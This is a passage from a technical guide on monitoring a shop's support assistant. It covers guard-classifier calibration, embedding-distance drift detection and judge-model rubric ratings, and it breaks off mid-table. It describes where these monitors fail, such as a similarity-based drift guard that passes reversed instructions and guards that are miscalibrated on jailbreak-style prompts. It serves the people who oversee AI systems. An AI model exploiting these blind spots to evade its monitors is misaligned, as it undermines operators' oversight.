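| Score | Messages | Mean score | Share abusive | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 400 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.012 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
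| 0.8–1.0 | 400 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.048 |

The ECE is 0.075, and most of it comes from the top bin, where the classifier is overconfident.

Researchers who study guards usually compute a slightly different version of the ECE. They bin items by the guard's confidence in whichever label it chose, so a score of 0.05 counts as 95% confidence in "safe", and compare confidence with accuracy. This can hide an error that matters for monitoring. Suppose 500 messages score 0.05 and none are abusive, while another 500 score 0.95 and 90% are abusive. The guard's confidence is 95% for every message and its overall accuracy is also 95%, so this version of the ECE is zero. Yet every score is 0.05 too high, and the mean score would put the abuse rate at 50% instead of 45%. An operator who wants to estimate rates should bin items by score instead.

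### What tests of guard models found

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 public benchmarks. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for answers (MD-Judge). On one set of prompts, several guards gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence, far more than their accuracy justified. Even a guard that classified well could be poorly calibrated. On prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, where precision is the share of flags that are correct. The researchers excluded hosted services such as the Perspective API, a toxicity scorer, because their scores can't be read directly as probabilities.

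They also tried some simple repairs. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant T, which changes the scores but not their order. With T = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81. WildGuard's average error on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0% when T was chosen on one small dataset and applied to the rest. Another method adjusts for the guard's verdict on an empty input. It cut WildGuard's error on HarmBench prompts from 6.3% to 0.1%, but raised its error on OpenAI's moderation dataset from 33.8% to 58.7%. The HarmBench result means little because all 239 prompts are unsafe, so a guard that confidently calls everything unsafe will look perfectly calibrated.

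Those guards are old now, but Lek and colleagues found a similar split between ranking and calibration in 2026. They measured ranking by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all thresholds.

| Guard | Average AUPRC | Average F1 | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.0875 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.0951 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.1091 |
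| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.1384 |

Qwen3Guard had the best ranking in the whole comparison but the least reliable confidence of these four. Llama Guard 3 ranked worse than the other three but came second on calibration.

The ECE column averages results on seven English datasets: ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation, XSTest, SafeRLHF, BeaverTails, XSTest-Response and PHTest. (The other two columns omit PHTest, which contains only harmless prompts.) LLaDA-Guard's error ranged from 0.019 on XSTest-Response to 0.160 on OpenAI Moderation, where Llama Guard 3's error was 0.071. Qwen3Guard was better calibrated than LLaDA-Guard on BeaverTails. An average of 0.0875 is an improvement, but it does not predict the error on the shop's messages.

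The comparison also depends on what counts as unsafe. Qwen3Guard scores higher in loose mode on some datasets, but Lek and colleagues ran it in strict mode, which they describe as its best-performing variant. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, switching the 8B model from strict to loose raises its F1 from 68.9% to 82.8% on ToxicChat and from 68.8% to 81.3% on OpenAI Moderation. Both loose scores are higher than LLaDA-Guard's 77.6% and 75.1%. On Aegis, which has a stricter policy, the same switch lowers F1 from 91.4% to 76.0%.

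Calibration figures vary just as much. For the smallest Qwen3Guard model on OpenAI Moderation, Lek and colleagues report a calibration error of 28.8%, while Pham and colleagues report 4.5%. The most likely explanation is that the two teams treated "controversial" differently, since the first study's F1 is close to Qwen's strict figure and the second's is close to the loose one. Much of the apparent miscalibration may therefore be disagreement about what counts as harmful. An operator can settle that only by labelling a sample under its own policy.

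### A score of 0.9 when abuse is rare

Even a perfectly calibrated score is calibrated for a particular base rate. Lek and colleagues trained LLaDA-Guard on 40,000 examples, half of them unsafe, and its formula assumes that safe and unsafe inputs are equally common. Unsafe prompts also made up 13% of ToxicChat and 31% of OpenAI Moderation in the versions of those test sets that Liu and colleagues used, whereas perhaps 1% of the shop's messages are abusive.

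Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a dataset in which half the messages are abusive. Among messages in that dataset that score about 0.9, nine are abusive for every harmless one. Since the dataset has as many abusive messages as harmless ones, a score of about 0.9 must be nine times as common among the abusive messages.

The shop applies the classifier to 10,000 messages, of which 100 are abusive. If 10% of the abusive messages score about 0.9, that makes 10. Harmless messages get this score a ninth as often, or 1.11% of the time, which makes 110 out of 9,900. Only 10 of the 120 messages with this score are abusive, so at the shop a score of 0.9 means about an 8% probability of abuse.

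In general, if π_old is the base rate in the calibration data and π_new is the base rate in live traffic, the corrected probability p satisfies

logit(p) = logit(s) + logit(π_new) − logit(π_old),

where logit(x) = ln[x/(1 − x)]. Going from 50% to 1% subtracts 4.6 from every logit.

| Score calibrated at a 50% base rate | Probability at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 50% |
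| 0.999 | 91% |

The correction can also raise scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) applies it to a case where positives have become more common, so the old scores are too low.

Reweighting for a new mix of abusive and harmless messages assumes that each kind still looks the same as before. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tests cases where this assumption holds and cases where it doesn't, using requests to a virtual assistant, some of which are outside its scope. When the share of out-of-scope requests rose to 30%, the precision of the old decision rule fell to 0.753. Reweighting restored it to 0.935, but the system could then decide only 45.5% of cases.

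A change in the correct labels, as when the shop shortens its returns window, is much harder to repair because the texts stay the same. In *Available Guardrails*, a monitor that checked 2,000 cases detected a 2.5% shift of this kind only 11.3% of the time.

### Three ways to summarize a day

The shop could chart the mean raw score, the share of messages above a threshold, or the sum of the calibrated probabilities. The sum estimates the number of abusive messages. For example, twelve messages that each have a probability of 1/12 together count as one expected case.

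The table shows how three changes among 10,000 messages affect each summary. The threshold is a raw score of 0.90. The calibrated probabilities come from the formula above with a base rate of 1%, so they normally sum to about 100.

| Change in raw scores | Mean raw score | Share above 0.90 | Sum of calibrated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 messages go from 0.60 to 0.89 | +0.0145 | No change | +30 |
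| 500 messages go from 0.89 to 0.91 | +0.0010 | +5 points | +9 |
| 9,000 messages go from 0.02 to 0.035 | +0.0135 | No change | +1 |

In the first row, a large group of messages has become much more suspicious without crossing the threshold, so the flag rate stays flat while the expected number of abusive messages rises by 30%. In the second row, a tiny change in scores produces an alarming jump in flags. The change in the third row might happen if the shop's app began adding a standard greeting to messages. It moves the mean almost as much as the change in the first row but adds hardly any abuse.

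The calibrated sum gives the most sensible answer in all three rows, but it understates changes in the base rate. Suppose that abusive messages have an average calibrated probability of 0.40 and harmless ones 0.006. With 100 abusive messages, the sum is about 100. With 200, it is only about 139, because the calibration still assumes a base rate of 1%. The chart would show a 39% rise when abuse had doubled. (Correcting this, or correcting a flagged rate, takes an estimate of how the scorer behaves on each kind of message.)

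The share of messages scoring above a threshold, or flag rate, is still worth charting if crossing that threshold triggers an action, such as human review, because it predicts the reviewers' workload. The raw mean needs no labels, so it is a reasonable stopgap until the shop has labelled enough messages to calibrate. The choice between the mean and the flag rate matters less for an overconfident guard. If nearly every score is close to 0 or 1, few messages lie just below any threshold, and the mean and flag rate move together.

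### New material, languages and long conversations

Pham and colleagues show that calibration can fail on unfamiliar material. They tested six public guards on three benchmarks. One consists of logs of AI agents using tools, and the other two require the guard to apply a policy supplied with the input. Each guard had a calibration error above 30% on at least one benchmark. The smallest Qwen3Guard model's calibration error was 4.5% on OpenAI Moderation but 49.2% on the agent logs, where its F1 was 9.8%.

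Pham and colleagues then retrained that model on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten as a prompt, an answer, a conversation and two kinds of agent log. Its error rates on the three benchmarks fell to between 5.9% and 10.0%, which suggests much of the failure came from the format. But the training data was synthetic, and the researchers don't claim the model will work on new subjects.

Another possible remedy is a second model that estimates whether the guard's verdict is correct. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested several such models on 13 datasets they were not trained on, and even the best combination had an average calibration error of 0.206.

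Replacing the monitored model can also change the scorer's error. Liu and colleagues grouped one set of answers by the model that wrote them, and Llama Guard 2's error ranged from 5.8% for Qwen's answers to 39.4% for Zephyr's. The groups were small (62 and 33 answers), and with 15 bins chance alone produces sizeable gaps, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, an operator who upgrades the assistant and sees the score change can't assume that the assistant's safety has changed by that amount.

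The gap between a guard model's scores in different languages depends heavily on the model. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives WildGuard an F1 of 93.9% in English and 17.3% in Arabic. The 8B Qwen3Guard model in strict mode scores 92.1% in English and 88.4% in Arabic, and averages 83.9% over 30 less common languages. The gap also depends on the test. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports an F1 for WildGuard of 82.2% in English and 78.0% in Arabic. It also reports that Qwen3Guard does better in loose mode than in strict mode, the reverse of the RTP-LX result.

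When a guard detects abuse better in one language than another, a change in the mix of languages can create a false trend. Suppose it catches 90% of abusive messages in English and 30% in Arabic. If Arabic messages grow from 5% to 25% of the traffic, its overall sensitivity falls from 87% to 75%, and the number of correct flags drops by 14% even though customers are as abusive as before. Charting each language separately prevents this.

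Prompt length can also make classifiers less accurate. Lek and colleagues padded prompts with harmless filler and moved the harmful passage around. Several ordinary guards did much worse when the passage came early in a long prompt, while LLaDA-Guard stayed close to its best performance. Padding only crudely approximates a real 40-turn conversation, where harm may build up gradually without any single passage containing it.

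A guard that reads the whole conversation may also label a safe answer unsafe because the prompt was unsafe. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe answers with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. The share of answers that Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe was 42 percentage points higher with the unsafe prompts, compared with 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. If unsafe prompts went from 1% to 5% of the shop's traffic and the assistant answered them all safely, a monitor built on Qwen3Guard could still show the share of unsafe answers rising by about 1.7 points. ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for prompts and answers, showed almost no such effect.

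## Embedding distances

A classifier detects only what its developers labelled. If hundreds of customers began asking about a recalled kettle, the shop's abuse classifier wouldn't detect the change. An embedding distance would probably rise, because it compares new texts with old ones, and nobody has to describe the change in advance. But the operator can't tell from a large distance what changed or whether the change matters.

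### Vectors and cosine similarity

An embedding model splits a text into tokens and gives each token a vector. It then adjusts each vector for the surrounding tokens, so "return" gets different numbers in "return policy" and "return flight". To get one vector for the whole text, some models average the token vectors and others use the vector of one special token. OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, from 2022, produces 1,536 numbers per text. Developers train these models on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, until the vectors in a pair are closer to each other than to the vectors of unrelated texts.

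The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖a‖ is the length of a. For the toy vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. Doubling a vector doesn't change its cosine with anything, because only direction counts.

The formula (1 − cosine)/2 turns a cosine of 0.96 into a distance of 0.02. The cosine can be as low as −1, but *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025), a study of automated grading, notes that for text embeddings it falls between 0 and 1 in practice, which keeps the distance at or below 0.5. Many tools report 1 − cosine without halving it, so an operator who copies a threshold from another tool should check which scale it uses.

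Many models also scale every vector to length 1. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) shows that 1 − cosine then equals half the squared straight-line distance, so both measures rank neighbours in the same order.

### Distance from a reference

A single text can be scored by its distance from a fixed reference, such as the answer about returns that the shop's staff approved. This suits questions with one right answer and only a few natural ways to phrase it. If staff have approved several answers, the score can be the distance to the nearest one.

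The reference can also be the centre of a topic. The operator averages the vectors of, say, 2,000 baseline answers about returns,

c = (1/n) Σ x_i,

and scores each new answer by its distance from c. If the assistant replies to a returns question with a poem, the poem should land far from the centre. Answers about opening hours probably lie closer together than answers to complaints, so a single threshold for all topics would flag too many complaints. Ranking each distance against the baseline for its own topic avoids this.

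What a message is compared with can matter more than which vectors represent it. *Joint Detection of Fraud and Concept Drift in Online Conversations* (2025) tested detectors that look for the message at which a conversation changes course. With ordinary messages as the reference, an embedding-based detector flagged 93% of the 316 conversations that changed course, but also 35% of the 84 that didn't. Its balanced score was 0.715, compared with 0.581 for a detector based on word counts. With a window of messages from the same conversation as the reference, both detectors scored about 0.44, and false alarms reached 99%. Even the better reference needed enough examples for tuning. With only 40 training conversations, the embedding-based detector scored 0.486 on the official test set, below the 0.5 it had to beat.

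### Distance between two periods

The other use is to compare whole collections, such as the baseline weeks and the current week. Let x_1, …, x_n be the baseline vectors and y_1, …, y_m the new ones.

The simplest measure is the distance between the two means, ‖x̄ − ȳ‖. It takes little compute, but it is unaffected by changes that leave the mean in place. In one dimension, for example, suppose all the baseline texts sit at 0, and half of this week's texts sit at −1 and half at +1. The distance between the means is 0, although every text this week is at distance 1 from the baseline texts.

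Maximum mean discrepancy, which Arthur Gretton and colleagues set out in 2012, can detect this change. It adds the average similarity between pairs of baseline texts to the average similarity between pairs of new texts, then subtracts twice the average similarity between baseline and new texts. *MMD-Flagger* (2025) gives the unbiased estimate:

MMD² = [1/(n(n−1))] Σ_{i≠i′} k(x_i, x_i′) + [1/(m(m−1))] Σ_{j≠j′} k(y_j, y_j′) − [2/(nm)] Σ_i Σ_j k(x_i, y_j).

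The function k, called the kernel, measures how similar two vectors are. If k is the product x · y, MMD² estimates the squared distance between the means, so it still misses differences in spread and shape. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)), also responds to those differences. In the one-dimensional example with σ = 1 and large samples, the three averages are 1, 0.568 and 0.607, so MMD² is 1 + 0.568 − 2 × 0.607, or about 0.35. The maximum with this kernel is 2, so halving MMD² puts it on the usual scale, although the estimate can fall slightly below 0 when nothing has changed. Comparing two full days at the shop would take about 200 million kernel calculations, but comparing samples of 1,000 conversations from each day takes only 2 million.

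An operator can also train a classifier to tell the periods apart. The operator labels baseline texts 0 and new texts 1, fits a simple model such as logistic regression to half of the vectors, and computes the AUROC on the other half. A value near 0.5 means the classifier separates the periods about as well as chance. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) used a similar method on 5,000 sentences from each of several language models and treated a high error rate as a sign that two sources were close. It measured errors on the same sentences used for training, which makes sources look easier to separate than they are. Testing on the other half of the texts prevents this.

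AUROC measures how easily a classifier can separate two periods, which can differ a lot from how much has changed. If 10% of this week's conversations are about the kettle recall and the rest are like the baseline, even the best classifier reaches an AUROC of only 0.55 (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5). If the assistant starts every answer with "Happy holidays", the AUROC will be close to 1.

The last measure divides the texts into clusters and compares the clusters' shares. In the version by Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, an algorithm called k-means first finds k groups in the baseline vectors and records the centre of each. Every new text then goes to the nearest centre. If P holds the baseline shares and Q the new ones, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

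JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), with M = (P + Q)/2,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for periods with no cluster in common.

Suppose that before Christmas the shop's questions move from returns to delivery:

| Cluster | P | Q | M | P log₂(P/M) | Q log₂(Q/M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1610 | −0.1245 |
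| Sizing | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Delivery | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1170 | 0.1660 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0440 | 0.0415 |

The divergence is the average of 0.0440 and 0.0415, or about 0.043. That looks small for a week in which a fifth of conversations moved to another topic. For small changes, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so if only a tenth had moved, it would be 0.011. Some software reports the square root instead, which here is 0.21.

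Two samples of identical traffic will also show some distance. With ten clusters, a large baseline and only 100 new conversations, chance alone produces an average divergence of about 0.016, more than a third of the Christmas figure. With 10,000 new conversations, it produces less than 0.0002. *VIBE* (2025), a benchmark for vector search, accounts for this by comparing each distance with the distance between two samples from the same collection. In one dataset, the maximum mean discrepancy was 0.2084 between documents and queries, compared with 0.0022 between two samples of documents. The shop can get a similar reference distance by randomly splitting its baseline in two.

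### Tests on real collections

Gupta and colleagues tested their cluster method on newsgroup posts, online comments and food reviews. They created shifts in the posts and comments by changing the share of some categories, and they compared reviews from later years with those from 2006 and 2007. They tried six ways of turning text into vectors. Word2Vec, an older method based on single words, responded poorly to the shifts. Weighted word counts and BERT, an early language model, were inconsistent. Two OpenAI embedding models and the Universal Sentence Encoder from 2018 did well, and none of the three was consistently best. Adding clusters made the method more sensitive, up to somewhere between 6 and 10 clusters. The study measured how strongly the drift value responded to a shift, but a strong response is less useful if the value also fluctuates when nothing has changed.

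The researchers, most of whom worked for the monitoring company Fiddler, also described a deployment on an online design platform. They used 500,000 search queries as the baseline and computed a daily drift value for 1.3 million later queries. In the fifth week, the value rose and stayed high. Most of the increase came from one cluster of gibberish and non-English queries, which a change in the data pipeline had affected. Users of the system wanted to know what each cluster contained, so the company added example texts and lists of distinctive words.

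Later comparisons have used chatbot conversations. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) used four measures to compare prompts from WildChat, a public log of about a million requests to OpenAI models. One was MAUVE, which also groups embeddings and compares the groups, but gives 1 for identical collections and values near 0 for very different ones. MAUVE averaged 0.54 between earlier and later prompts and 0.05 between prompts from different places. Of the four measures, it best distinguished these shifts from random splits.

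No measure has proved clearly best. Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, count how many reference texts have another reference text as their nearest neighbour, and describe the result as competitive with kernel methods, not better. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, argue that if a measure is fixed in advance, a narrow one can miss unexpected changes and a broad one responds weakly to all changes. Their monitor instead learns from incoming data which direction to watch.

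### What embeddings miss

Embeddings are much better at capturing what a text is about than what it claims. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a "drift guard", a check meant to stop an AI agent from changing an instruction's meaning while rewriting it. The guard raised an alarm if the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the old and new versions fell below 0.60. It caught none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. Their similarities ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997, and changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" gave 0.9608.

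A lower threshold would have made no difference, and a higher one would have helped little, because faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993. Reversing an instruction can take one word, while a faithful paraphrase may replace nearly every word. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that kept equal amounts of the original wording, the two best embedding setups separated them with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. Those embeddings must therefore contain information about negation, but ordinary differences in wording affect the scores much more. The exact figures are uncertain because the test sets had only ten pairs per condition and one annotator.

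*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) made small changes to English texts, using edits from *Sentence Smith* (2025), and tested whether embedding models placed the original or the altered version closer to a translation of the original. Across more than 275 languages, the models handled negation best and did worse when the edit replaced a word with its opposite or swapped who did what to whom. This result is compatible with the failed drift guard, because a model that gives the original 0.97 and the negated version 0.95 passes the translation test, but a threshold of 0.60 accepts both.

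"Anna owes Ben a refund" and "Ben owes Anna a refund" contain the same words, and the vectors of two long conversations that differ only in this sentence may be almost the same. Replacing one customer's name with another's may have a similarly small effect, since it also changes only a few tokens.

Embeddings handle numbers poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two candidate answers that differed only in the number, for instance 20% and 5%. On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Results varied with the number format. The best model reached 74% on numbers such as 0.8, while the average for four-digit whole numbers was 50%. This test is harder than detecting a changed number, because the model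 must match the number to a condition. But Frias found that changed quantities were among the drift guard's worst cases, and that the altered instructions usually scored closer to the original than faithful rewrites did. The shop should therefore not rely on embeddings to detect that "30 days" has become "14 days".

Embedding distance from an approved answer is a poor test of truth for the same reasons. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025), a reference answer's negation was more similar to it than nearly every other sentence compared. Frias also tested an answer grader from LlamaIndex, a popular toolkit, that accepts answers with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. It accepted 42.5% to 85% of wrong answers, depending on the embedding setup, and accepted right answers only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points more often than wrong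 ones.

Embeddings also capture details less well in long texts. If a model averages its token vectors, a 15-token sentence directly contributes 1% of the average for a 1,500-token conversation. Michail and colleagues found that accuracy was about 15% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences, although each edit still changed only one sentence.

Text near the start of a document can also affect its embedding more than text near the end. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, found that adding or removing text at the start lowered the cosine by up to 12.3% more than doing so at the end. Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document in every possible order. In both models they tested, the first article had the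 most influence on the document's vector. At the shop, a conversation's vector may mostly reflect the customer's opening question, while the wrong refund promise comes in the last reply. Embedding each reply separately reduces the problem but produces more vectors to store and compare.

### Distance has no direction

Suppose the shop's approved answer omits the exception for sale items. If the assistant starts mentioning the exception, its answers become more accurate but move further from the reference. If it starts inventing a restocking fee, the distance could rise by the same amount.

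A change in the mix of topics can change a distance even when quality stays the same. In the Christmas example, the divergence rose to 0.043 because customers asked more about delivery. If answers on every topic averaged 0.82 for quality before and after, overall quality stayed at 0.82. Conversely, if every answer about returns became wrong but still landed in the returns cluster, the divergence would stay at 0. Comparing answers within each topic removes most of the effect of the mix, although the questions within a topic can also change, for example when questions about returns come to be mostly about shoes.

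Larger distances sometimes go with worse performance. Seegmiller and Preum trained models on one set of prompts and compared them with models trained on prompts from the target period, place or user group. The first set of models lost 73% of the comparisons on average, as scored by the judge model, and over time both the distance and the losses grew. This figure doesn't measure how much worse their outputs were. The models were fairly small and specialized, and a large general model might cope better with new prompts.

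*Detecting the Machine* (2026), a study of programs that recognize AI-written text, trained a detector on ChatGPT's output and tested it on other models. The detector's performance tended to drop less on models whose texts lay further from ChatGPT's, the opposite of what the researchers expected. This held for all three distances they computed. Some distant texts may have been unusual in ways that made them easier to recognize. An operator therefore has to check with labelled examples whether distance predicts failures in its own system.

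### Replacing the embedding model

Old and new vectors are not comparable if they come from different embedding models. Sometimes this is obvious because the vectors have different lengths. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, for example, ada-002 produced 1,536 numbers and its predecessor produced 1,024. Even when the lengths match, the 200th number in one model's vectors has no particular relation to the 200th in the other's.

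An operator who still has the baseline texts can re-embed them with the new model and make comparisons again, but the distances won't be on the old scale. Gupta and colleagues got different drift values from the same texts depending on the model, so the operator also has to set new thresholds.

Two embedding models can preserve the same information and still give different distances. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Tripling the first coordinate turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine is 0.8. Dividing that coordinate by 3 undoes the change, so no information is lost. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes this point for reversible linear changes in general. Such a change can also alter the clusters, the distance between means and the maximum mean discrepancy. The AUROC of a period classifier is less sensitive to it, because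 a plain logistic regression can adjust its weights to compensate. A new model usually changes more than the scale of its coordinates, though.

The shop can run both models on the same traffic for a few weeks, then start a new series and mark the break on the chart. It should also re-embed an anchor set every day, which needs no labels for this purpose. Any difference in the vectors beyond rounding means that the provider has changed the model. (Judge models can drift in a similar way, but their answers normally vary a little between runs, which makes the change harder to spot.)

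### Can cosine similarity be arbitrary?

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that the scale of the coordinates can be arbitrary even within one model. They studied recommender systems that approximate a table X of users and items by XABᵀ, where each row of B is the vector of one item. Let D be any diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal. Replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹ leaves every prediction unchanged, because

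(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = ADD⁻¹Bᵀ = ABᵀ.

Rescaling by D stretches the item vectors along some axes, which changes the cosines between them. One common training objective depends only on the product ABᵀ, which the rescaling leaves unchanged, so training does not favour one D over another. In an extreme case, one choice of D gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0.

The proof covers linear models trained with that objective. Another common objective penalizes the two matrices separately and leaves no such freedom. Steck and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the resulting cosines are the best measure of similarity. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems but don't demonstrate it.

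Bouhsine replies that the problem is the training, not the cosine. If training forces every vector to have length 1, the axes normally can't be stretched without breaking that rule. The proof overlooks special arrangements in which the stretched vectors keep their length, but these are unlikely with thousands of items. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training is too late, because the stretching has already changed their directions. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Steck and colleagues also recommend training with cosine similarity.

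Developers of modern text-embedding models generally do this, so the 2024 proof doesn't apply directly to these models. Cosines between their embeddings can still be a bad measure of meaning. The drift guard that Frias audited used one of these models and gave a pair of opposite medical instructions a score of 0.96.

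## Rubric ratings given by a judge model

An operator who wants to know whether two instructions contradict each other can ask a judge model. The judge receives the whole conversation and any documents the operator supplies, so it can compare the "30 days" in an answer with the "14 days" in the current returns policy. When the policy changes, the operator only has to paste in the new text. Unlike a classifier score or an embedding distance, a judge's rating can come with a reason, which staff can check against the conversation.

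### A rubric for the support assistant

Suppose the shop wants to track whether its assistant describes the returns policy accurately. Its rubric could be this short:

| Rating | Accuracy about the returns policy |
|---|---|
| 4 | Gives every rule that applies to this customer, all correctly |
| 3 | Correct, but leaves out a detail that wouldn't change what the customer does |
| 2 | Correct as far as it goes, but leaves out a rule that could change what the customer does |
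| 1 | Gets a rule wrong, at no cost to the customer |
| 0 | Gets a rule wrong in a way that could cost the customer money |

The judge's prompt contains the rubric, the current policy, the full conversation and these instructions:

> Rate only whether the assistant describes the returns policy accurately. Ignore tone and length. First give your reason in one or two sentences and quote the rule that matters most. Then give a whole number from 0 to 4. If the conversation isn't about returns, write "not applicable".

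Without the last instruction, the judge would have to invent a rating for every conversation about delivery times, and those ratings would end up in the daily mean.

Now suppose a customer wants to return a coat bought in the sale. The assistant explains how to send it back within 14 days and doesn't mention that the shop won't take back sale items. The judge might write:

> The 14-day window is correct, but the policy says "sale items cannot be returned" and the assistant left this out. Rating: 2

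Dividing by 4 turns the rating into a score of 0.50.

### Four ways to get the number

The simplest method is to use the rating that the judge writes. But just before writing it, the judge has a probability for each digit, as a guard model does for each label. Two answers that both get a 2 can have quite different probabilities:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Expected rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
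| Answer about the coat | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.47 | 0.37 |
| Answer with a small omission | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 2.37 | 0.59 |

The expected rating is Σ r × p(r), where p(r) is the probability of rating r. If the judge puts some probability on tokens that aren't ratings, the operator first divides each p(r) by the sum of all the p(r). G-Eval, a method that Yang Liu and colleagues published in 2023, popularized this calculation. *TrustJudge* (2025) explains that taking the most likely rating instead discards how sure the judge was. The expected rating loses some of this information too, since it is 2 both when the judge is certain of a 2 and when it gives 0 and 4 equal probability.

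Expected ratings usually work better than stated ones. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) found that using expected ratings improved a judge's average accuracy at picking the better of two answers by up to 5 percentage points. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found that expected ratings usually beat single hard ratings, though no one range of scores worked best across judges and datasets. The gain shrinks when the judge reasons before rating. According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), reasoning tends to concentrate the probability on one rating, and leaving out the reasoning often improves performance. The shop could ask for the rating before the reason, but then the reason can't have influenced the rating.

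If the provider doesn't supply token probabilities, the operator can call the judge several times and average the ratings, which approximates the expectation. For the shop's daily mean, though, rating more conversations is a better use of the money. Suppose true quality varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 0.25, and repeated calls on one conversation vary with a standard deviation of 0.20. With 10,000 calls, rating 10,000 conversations once each gives the mean a standard error of 0.0032, while rating 2,000 conversations five times each gives 0.0059. Repeated calls are more useful when a decision depends on a single conversation, such as whether to send the customer an apology.

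The fourth method replaces the scale with yes/no checks, and the score is the share of checks the answer passes. The shop might check whether the answer includes the right return window, any exception that applies, who pays the postage and how to start a return. If the answer about the coat fails only the second check, it scores 0.75. Each check is easy to verify, but the score weights them equally, even though failing the second check makes the other three irrelevant here.

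So the same answer scores 0.50, 0.37 or 0.75 depending on the method, and the shop should pick one and keep to it.

### Combining several criteria

The shop might also rate whether the assistant solved the problem and how polite it was, then combine the three scores:

S = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.3 × resolution + 0.2 × tone.

An answer that scores 0 for accuracy can still get a total of 0.50. With these weights, raising tone from 0.5 to 1 offsets a fall of 0.2 in accuracy. If the shop would never accept that trade-off, it shouldn't use a plain weighted mean. It could set the total to 0 whenever accuracy is 0, or use the lowest of the three scores as the total.

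How much a criterion moves the total depends on how much its score varies as well as on its weight. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.5 and resolution a weight of 0.3, and their daily scores have standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.03. Their contributions to the total then have standard deviations of 0.005 and 0.009, so resolution moves the total more even though accuracy has the larger weight.

A judge that likes an answer overall may also rate it a little higher on every criterion, an effect researchers call halo. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judge models rate 977 Brazilian practice-exam essays on five criteria. He measured halo as the correlation that remained between criteria after removing the effect of overall essay quality. When six of the cheaper judges rated each criterion in a separate call, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. At the prices Li gave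 for a cheap judge, five calls per conversation would cost the shop 10 dollars a day instead of 2. Human raters also show halo, and in a matched comparison no judge showed more of it than the worse of two trained people.

### Errors in the ratings

Judges tend to use only part of the scale. Girrbach and colleagues gave 12 judges pairs of answers, of which GPT-4 had preferred one. On a 10-point scale, two of the judges gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. Ties were common:

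| Llama 3 70B as judge | Preferred answer rated higher | Tie | Rejected answer rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-point scale | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| 10-point scale | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |

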